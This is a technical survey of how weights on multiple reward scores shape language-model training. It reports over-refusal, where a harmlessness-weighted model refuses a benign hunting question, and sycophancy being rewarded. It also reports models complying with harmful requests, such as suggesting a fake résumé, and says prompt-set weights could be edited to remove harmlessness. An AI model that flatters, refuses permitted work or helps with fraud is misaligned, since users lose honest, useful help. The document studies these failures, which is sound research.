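Multiplying by any score $R$ and summing over the answers gives the change in its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[RS] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[S]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

A small step therefore raises $R$ only if answers with a high combined score also tend to have a high $R$, averaged over prompts. For the weighted sum $S = r + wR$,

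$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,S) = \mathrm{Cov}(R,r) + w\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

so $R$ rises when $w$ is greater than $-\mathrm{Cov}(R,r)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$. If every answer to a prompt has the same $R$, both terms are zero and no weight has any effect. Harmlessness in the safety experiment was close to this case.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a true answer, which scores 1 for truth and 0 for preference, or a false one, which scores 0 for truth and 2 for preference. The covariance between the truth and preference scores is −0.5, and the variance of the truth score is 0.25.

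| Weight on truth | Total, true answer | Total, false answer | Covariance of truth with total | Share of true answers after a step of $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | +0.25 | 52.5% |

At a weight of 1, the objective includes truth and training still makes the model less truthful.

With more than two answers, the covariance can change sign as the policy changes. In the three-answer example from the first section, a weight of 1.2 gives totals of 2 for the fluent false answer, 2.2 for the correct one and 1.2 for "I don't know". If all three start out equally likely, the share of answers without false claims first falls from 67% to about 62% because the model abstains less often, then rises as the correct answer replaces the false one. A developer who stopped training early would wrongly conclude that the weight was too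 low.

The law predicted only some of the declines in the experiments. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, far more than any other score, and it declined as predicted. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak and coverage on XSum collapsed, although their covariances were almost never negative. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes only a single step, but this can't fully explain the declines, because many small steps with positive covariance should add up to a rise. A more likely reason is that a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so its updates differ from the ideal reweighting. Averages over all of training could also hide a period when negative covariances were more common.

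### COVER: raising a weight before the score falls

COVER tracks the covariance between each score and the advantage, which measures how far an answer's combined score is above average. It keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ for each score $m$ and compares it with a target $c_m^*$:

$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \alpha\,\max\{0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m\}$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the weight and $\alpha$ sets how fast it changes. The weight rises while the covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same. A positive target lets COVER raise the weight before the covariance turns negative. The table shows the effect of the target for accuracy on MATH-500, using the Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters and three runs per row.

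| Target | Final weight share of accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The best setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, which closed less than half the gap to training on accuracy alone. It also made answers longer. The gains appeared only at targets of 0.20 and above, which the covariance never reached, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A schedule that steadily increased that weight might have done as well.

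Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights on IFEval by holding them at COVER's averages. This scored lower than COVER on following instructions (0.676 against 0.714) but higher on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729). They take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters, but the fixed weights could equally have reached a different point on the same trade-off.

COVER worked best when a score declined gradually. In a coding test, the share of working programs fell by 0.090 with COVER instead of 0.141 without it, though conciseness was again somewhat lower. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, while higher targets gave erratic results. The update rule also treats a score that has finished improving like one that training has neglected, because both have a covariance near zero, which is why harmlessness ended up with 71% of the weight.

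### Extra weight in business process diagrams

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic metrics scored each diagram from 0 to 1 for correct syntax, readability and how closely its meaning matched that of a reference diagram. The researchers compared weighting the three scores equally with weighting them 3:1:1, so that one score counted three times as much as each of the others.

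The table shows only the score that received extra weight. Some training runs started from a model already trained on example diagrams, and others from the general model.

| Model | Score with extra weight | After example diagrams: equal → extra | From the general model: equal → extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.664 → 0.769 |
| Llama | Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.885 → 0.929 |
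| Llama | Meaning | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.546 → 0.588 |
| Qwen | Syntax | 0.888 → 0.881 | 0.875 → 0.898 |
| Qwen | Readability | 0.923 → 0.946 | 0.920 → 0.938 |
| Qwen | Meaning | 0.567 → 0.548 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

Rombach and colleagues conclude from the first set of runs that equal weighting is the safest default. In five of those six cases, giving a score extra weight failed to improve it. In the runs from the general model, though, the score improved after it was given extra weight in five of six cases.

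Chance could explain much of this, because each setting had only one training run. Starting from the general Llama model, training with two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward gave syntax scores of 0.664 and 0.839. Extra weight on syntax looks helpful compared with the first version but harmful compared with the second. The averages also leave out invalid diagrams. After training on examples, Llama produced 102 valid diagrams out of 105 with equal weights but only 38 with extra weight on meaning.

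The researchers' explanation for the failures is still plausible. Their training method, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. If those answers hardly differ on the heavily weighted score, the comparison depends mostly on small, noisy differences.

### Normalising each score before adding

GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. A score that varies widely can then have much more influence than one that varies little. Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO, which normalises each score within the group before weighting the scores and adding them up. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the size of the updates stable as the number of scores grows.

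Take four answers to one prompt, with equal weights on preference and truth:

| Answer | Preference | Truth | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.23 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

GRPO ranks the answers D, B, C, A, the same order as without truth in the reward. GDPO puts the well-liked true answer, B, first and the less popular false answer, C, last.

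GDPO also preserves information about how many goals an answer meets. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail tests. Under GRPO, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO gives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second.

In five runs on tool-calling, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correct calls and correct format. On competition mathematics with a length limit, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% on one model and 2.3% on another. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that searches for information. Lu and Jiang did not include GDPO in their comparison.

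Normalising safety scores can magnify meaningless differences. If four harmless answers have toxicity probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002, dividing by their standard deviation makes the 0.001 difference as large as the difference in truthfulness in the table. A developer would need to ignore very small differences or set a minimum for the standard deviation.

Even with GDPO, changing a weight may not have the intended effect when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes the easy score regardless of the weights. They addressed this by awarding the easy score only if the answer reaches a set threshold on the hard one, for example by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. This improved the priority score more than a heavier weight alone did, and weights then had more of their intended effect. The same rule could withhold the preference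 reward from answers that fail a fact-check, though the fact-checker's mistakes would carry over into the reward.

### From rule-based scores to learned rewards

Lu and Jiang avoided learned preference rewards because scoring errors would have added noise. Li and colleagues used learned rewards when they compared GAPO, a gradient method, with Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B. MGDA can give most of the weight to a goal that is nearly complete, and GAPO corrects this.

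Suppose two scores have gradients at right angles, with lengths of 1 and 10. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients puts 99% of the weight on the shorter one, and both scores improve at the same rate. A short gradient often belongs to a score with little left to gain. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before finding the shortest average. With $p = 1$, the score with the longer gradient improves 10 times as fast as the other, and with $p = 2$, 100 times as fast.

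The results below are for PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset Lu and Jiang took their safety prompts from. These experiments use learned models of helpfulness and harm, whereas Lu and Jiang used a word count and a toxicity classifier.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 99.5% |
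| MGDA | 7.34 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 82.2% |

Here, training on either reward alone badly lowers the score on the other, a severe conflict that did not show in Lu and Jiang's safety scores. MGDA, which had the largest drop in accuracy on MATH-500, improved both scores. A ranking of weighting methods on rule-based scores is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform with learned rewards. The same learned models supplied the training rewards and these results, but GPT-4o also rated GAPO with $p = 1$ as strong on both.

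Li and colleagues also tested a version that lets the developer choose the weights. It generally beat a plain weighted sum when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but the plain sum did slightly better when they were 0.2 and 0.8.

The covariance law holds for any score, learned or not. A developer could sample several answers to each prompt, score them with the preference reward and the outcome metric, and estimate the smallest weight at which the metric should start to rise. The developer would need to update the estimate as the policy changes, and the weight would not transfer to a reward model with a different scale.

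Noise matters more with learned rewards. If random error accounts for half of a reward's variance within a group, GDPO's normalisation shrinks the real differences by about 29%, so the reward has less influence than its weight suggests. Systematic error is worse, because the law predicts only the measured score. On XSum, the faithfulness score had a positive covariance with the combined score and rose as predicted, but the summaries shrank to four tokens.

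## Weights estimated from preferences and then edited by hand

Setting every weight by trial and error is impractical when an objective has dozens of scores. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fitted 89 weights to rankings of answers, then changed a few to alter particular behaviours. Extra weight on helpfulness made models more helpful but also more harmful, and a penalty on sycophancy made them less sensitive to users' opinions. However, the rankings came from language models instead of people, and the training only selected among ready-made answers, which limited how far a model could exploit the reward.

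### From a constitution to 89 scores

Anthropic publishes a constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should behave. Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty. About 60% of them come from the parts on avoiding harm and being helpful.

Each item covers a single behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. Left-leaning and right-leaning arguments have separate items because an answer that argues both sides and one that argues neither would get the same score on a single item for political balance.

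Sycophancy is hard to judge from one answer because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model, and scores how much closer the original judgement was to what the user wanted to hear. The grader tests for discrimination with a similar comparison, removing demographic details instead.

Many of the 329 behaviours rarely occurred in the experiments. The researchers kept 89 behaviours, including any they planned to edit and all those whose scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no score that is "yes" 10% of the time.

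### Fitting the weights to a model's rankings

The experiments used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the candidate answers, ranked them, and was later fine-tuned. To rank them, it read the whole constitution and picked the best answer from a pool, then the best of those remaining, until none were left. This produced 800 rankings per model, covering political questions, harmful requests, feedback on writing and job recommendations.

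The reward is a weighted sum of the scores $\phi_k$, and the statistical model gives the probability that an answer comes first in a pool $S$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y), \qquad P(y \text{ first in } S) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{R(x,y')}}$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable.

On harmful requests, the fitted rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with public reward models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower on the other tasks. Gaebler and colleagues caution that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, because public reward models can favour sycophancy too.

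### Editing a weight and selecting answers

To put more weight on helpfulness, the researchers changed the reward to

$$R_{\text{new}}(x,y) = R(x,y) + b\,s\sum_{k \in H}\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $H$ contains four helpfulness items, such as engaging with the user's final goals, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers. At $b = 1$, one extra point on one of these items adds a full standard deviation. The researchers left the weights on all harm items unchanged.

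For each training prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest new reward and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. A harmful request had four candidates: two responses from a public dataset, a toned-down version of the more harmful of those two, and a refusal. The table gives an invented example with three of the four candidates and $s = 1$.

| Answer | Original reward | Sum of helpfulness scores | New reward, $b = 0.25$ | New reward, $b = 1$ |
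|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Toned-down answer | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Full harmful answer | −1.0 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The original reward selects the refusal, $b = 0.25$ selects the toned-down answer, and $b = 1$ selects the harmful one. The selected answer for a single prompt changes abruptly, but different prompts switch at different weights, so the training set as a whole can change gradually.

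Selection uses only the order of the rewards, so doubling every weight has no effect. It also limits exploitation of the reward, because the pools held two to nine answers and even a badly chosen weight can only lead to one of those being selected. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work under reinforcement learning, where over-optimisation is a greater risk.

### More help and more harm

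To test helpfulness, the researchers trained on 1,000 harmful requests and evaluated on 400 others. Half of the test requests came from categories left out of training, such as psychological harm and insults. They set $b$ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and infinity, which gives helpfulness absolute priority. In all three models, raising $b$ made answers more helpful and more harmful, including in the new categories.

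The test almost guaranteed this trade-off because the researchers kept only requests for which the dataset's more helpful answer was also the less safe one. The model that scored helpfulness also gave the top score for fully assisting with a harmful request and zero for refusing. The result therefore shows that the weight controls how readily a model complies with harmful requests, but not that helping with ordinary requests makes a model less safe.

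The researchers also moved weight between liberal and conservative arguments, using 2,000 questions on 25 topics. The models' political lean shifted with the weights, even on topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. The political weight had little effect on harm. Extra weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when its political weight was strongly conservative.

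Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some models fell below their untrained versions. Each test had 200 questions, so the margin of error could reach 7 points and hide a small loss. Each setting also had only one training run.

### An unwanted reward for sycophancy

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution it was given before ranking discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model could also reward sycophancy, but the incentive would not be visible. A single weight may mislead on its own because it describes the effect of sycophancy with the other 88 scores held constant, and some of those scores may overlap with it.

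To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked a model to rate a text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. The average difference between the two ratings measures how much the user's opinion affects the rating. They trained on 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, then tested on 200 more and on 200 arguments, a type of text not used in training.

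A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference in all three models, for both familiar and new types of text. The same penalty applied to moving away from the user's opinion, so a model could not score well by being contrary. At the strongest penalties, the difference was smaller than in any of the existing models tested for comparison. It did not disappear, partly because of grading errors. If the grader misses the sycophancy in an answer, that answer can still be selected even with an infinite penalty.

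### Why fitted weights cannot correct preference

The positive weight for Gemma illustrates a general limit. For two answers, let $a$ be 1 if the first won and 0 if it lost, and let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\phi_k$ be its leads in reward and in score $k$. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each weight is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - \sigma(\Delta R))\,\Delta\phi_k\big] = 0$$

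For every score, the fitted reward therefore predicts the same average gap between winning and losing answers as the labels show. If winning answers were more sycophantic on average, the reward predicts that winners will be more sycophantic by the same amount.

Suppose one score marks flattering answers, and readers prefer them to candid ones in 60% of comparisons. With no other scores in the model, the fitted weight is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and training will encourage flattery. Now suppose another score, from a fact-checker, marks true answers, but readers can't check the facts and choose the true answer only half the time. The fitted weight on truth is then $\log 1 = 0$, so the fact-checker's score has no effect in the cases where readers most need help judging answers.

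Someone has to supply the missing information. OpenAI did this by fitting its rule-based rewards to rankings derived from a safety policy, and Gaebler and colleagues did it by editing the weights by hand. They also tried allowing only positive weights on desirable behaviours and only negative weights on undesirable ones, and got similar results. This constraint stops the fit from rewarding sycophancy, but it would still allow a weight of zero on truth.

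### Gender bias that the scores cannot express

A reward can also block a bias by leaving out the information needed to learn it. In a hiring test, models chose between two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied the person's name and pronouns. They biased the preference labels by flipping each choice that went against the stereotype with a probability from 0 to 1. At a probability of 0, between 52% and 58% of the labels matched the stereotype, and at 1 they all did.

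More bias in the labels led to substantially more stereotyped recommendations with five ordinary reward models, but to little change with the weighted scores. The same pattern appeared in film recommendations, which were not part of the training. One of the 89 items measures whether gender changed the answer, but not which gender benefited, so no weight on it can reward stereotypes specifically. Limiting the signs of the weights made little difference, which suggests that the choice of scores protected against biased labels.

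The comparison somewhat favours the weighted scores, because the researchers fitted them to 200 hiring pairs and the unbiased rankings from the other three tasks, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 hiring pairs alone. Leaving information out also blocks legitimate preferences, and a bias can still enter through any score that correlates with it.

### Weights that depend on the prompt or the ratings

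A single set of weights may not suit every request, since safety should count heavily for a question about poisons and hardly at all for algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, which calculates the weights from each prompt. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, including correctness and safety, and a small network trained on preference pairs then assigns them nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

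RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. ArmoRM learned from additional ratings, so its prompt-dependent weights may explain only part of the gain.

Most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with response length, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. This is another edit by hand that preference data would not have produced, and it rests on a judgement that length alone should not raise the reward.

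*ENCORE* needs no training to set its weights, which depend on the entropy $H_k$ of each rule's ratings:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

A rule's entropy is highest when every possible rating is equally common. A rule whose entropy is 2 higher than another's gets about 37% as much weight. Across ten safety rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy at predicting human preferences was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. The table compares ways of weighting the same ten rules on RewardBench's safety tests.

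| Weights | All safety tests | Do Not Answer | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Set for each prompt, as in ArmoRM | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Most of ENCORE's lead came from Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to a rule's value, because a rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it never affects a ranking. Gaebler and colleagues instead dropped items with very low entropy, because such items show little about how answers differ.

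The paper also proves that training gives a rule a weight near zero if the rule doesn't rate preferred answers above rejected ones. Fitting weights to preferences will therefore give little weight to a truth score that preferences don't reflect. The theorem doesn't show that evenly spread ratings are useless, since a rule could use the whole scale and still always rate the preferred answer higher.

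### Models that take weights as an input

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to follow weights written in its prompt, so the weights don't have to be fixed in training. For each training prompt, their method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights that add up to 1 and has the model write two answers. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores wins, and the model takes a DPO step on the pair.

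The researchers tested MO-ODPO on helpfulness against harmlessness, and on the quality of summaries against their factual consistency. It had a better Pareto front than most competing methods, and its answers won by margins of 3% to 15% when scored by a separate model. The results depended on how the researchers drew the weights. Drawing too many extreme weights on the helpfulness task produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. On summaries, the model behaved nearly the same at every setting if too many of the weights were balanced.

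The same weights can also produce different behavior in different models. In one example, two models responded to a prompt about how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank, both with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while a model trained by reinforcement learning suggested a fake résumé. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

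Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, address the choice of training weights. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting its training towards the weights that the current model serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[\sum_m v_m\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,v)}\big[R_m(x,y)\big]\right]$$

Here $v$ is a list of weights that add up to 1, and the Dirichlet distribution $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ determines how often each list is drawn. The method alternates between adjusting $\alpha$ to lower the expected score and training the model to raise it.

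In a test of trading off harmlessness against helpfulness with Llama-2-7B, MAESTRO's weighted score at its worst setting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next-best method. Training it took about 9 GPU-hours, while training a separate model for each of 11 settings took 102. On summaries, three of the four competing methods scored higher than MAESTRO at their worst settings. The two scores in that test were almost independent, which left little trade-off to learn.

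Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B, but the model behaved almost the same whatever the weights were. They note that Gupta and colleagues had used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all of its parameters.

A high weight on harmlessness can also bring back over-refusal. The MAESTRO model was asked which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it gave a list. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

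### Predicting the result of a weight before training

A developer who wants fixed weights could preview several settings instead of training a model for each. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining models that each learned from a single reward. Let $\rho_r$ be the factor by which training on preference alone changes an answer's probability, and $\rho_R$ the same for the outcome metric alone. If both models reached their optimum with the same reference model and KL penalty, the best policy for $r + wR$ is

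$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\rho_r(x,y)\,\rho_R(x,y)^w$$

In the three-answer example from the first section, training on preference alone gives the false answer a share of 67%, the correct answer 24% and "I don't know" 9%. Training on the metric alone gives 16%, 42% and 42%. Multiplying the two sets of shares and rescaling gives 42%, 42% and 16%, the same result as training on both at $w = 1$. Training at $w = 2$ is equivalent to squaring the metric's shares before multiplying.

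Language models write one token at a time, so PoEM combines their probabilities token by token, which is only an approximation. In one test, Hamidieh and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models separately on ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety ratings, then predicted the results of mixtures with helpfulness weighted at 25%, 50% and 75%. All three predictions were closer than the reference model to the policy that reinforcement learning produced. For three mixtures in mathematics, PoEM predicted accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and answer length to within 15 tokens.

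Models trained with DPO were harder to predict. PoEM's rewards were close to theirs, but PoEM was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases.

PoEM can also estimate the effect of a new reward, if the existing models differ in the relevant ways. A coverage score, calculated from sample answers, indicates when this is likely. Of 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed on both reward and similarity to the trained model, compared with 15 of the other 27.

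The method is least reliable for predicting unintended effects, where a preview would be most valuable. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether it predicts them, and their coverage score can miss a rare answer that exploits the reward. A good preview is therefore a reason to try a weight, but the trained model still needs safety tests.

### Who should set the weights

Gaebler and colleagues write that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should follow. In their examples, a school might want a tutor that puts pupils' learning above doing their homework for them, and a laboratory might need biological information that a general assistant should withhold. These examples suggest that the developer should set limits and the organisation deploying the model should make such choices within them, because it knows its users and can be held responsible.

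Users are well placed to choose the length, tone and humour of answers. They could also choose how sure a model should be before it answers, since they know how much an error would harm them. But users should not be able to lower the weight on preventing serious harm, because other people may bear the consequences. They should not control the penalty for sycophancy either. Users in tests seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery, so many might lower the penalty without realising what they would lose.

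MO-ODPO and MAESTRO don't separate these decisions. Their weights are ordinary text in the prompt, so anyone who controls that text can set harmlessness to zero. Because the weights add up to 1, a request for 50% humour also leaves only half the weight for everything else, including harmlessness. A safer design would keep limits on serious harm outside the adjustable weights and enforce them at every setting.
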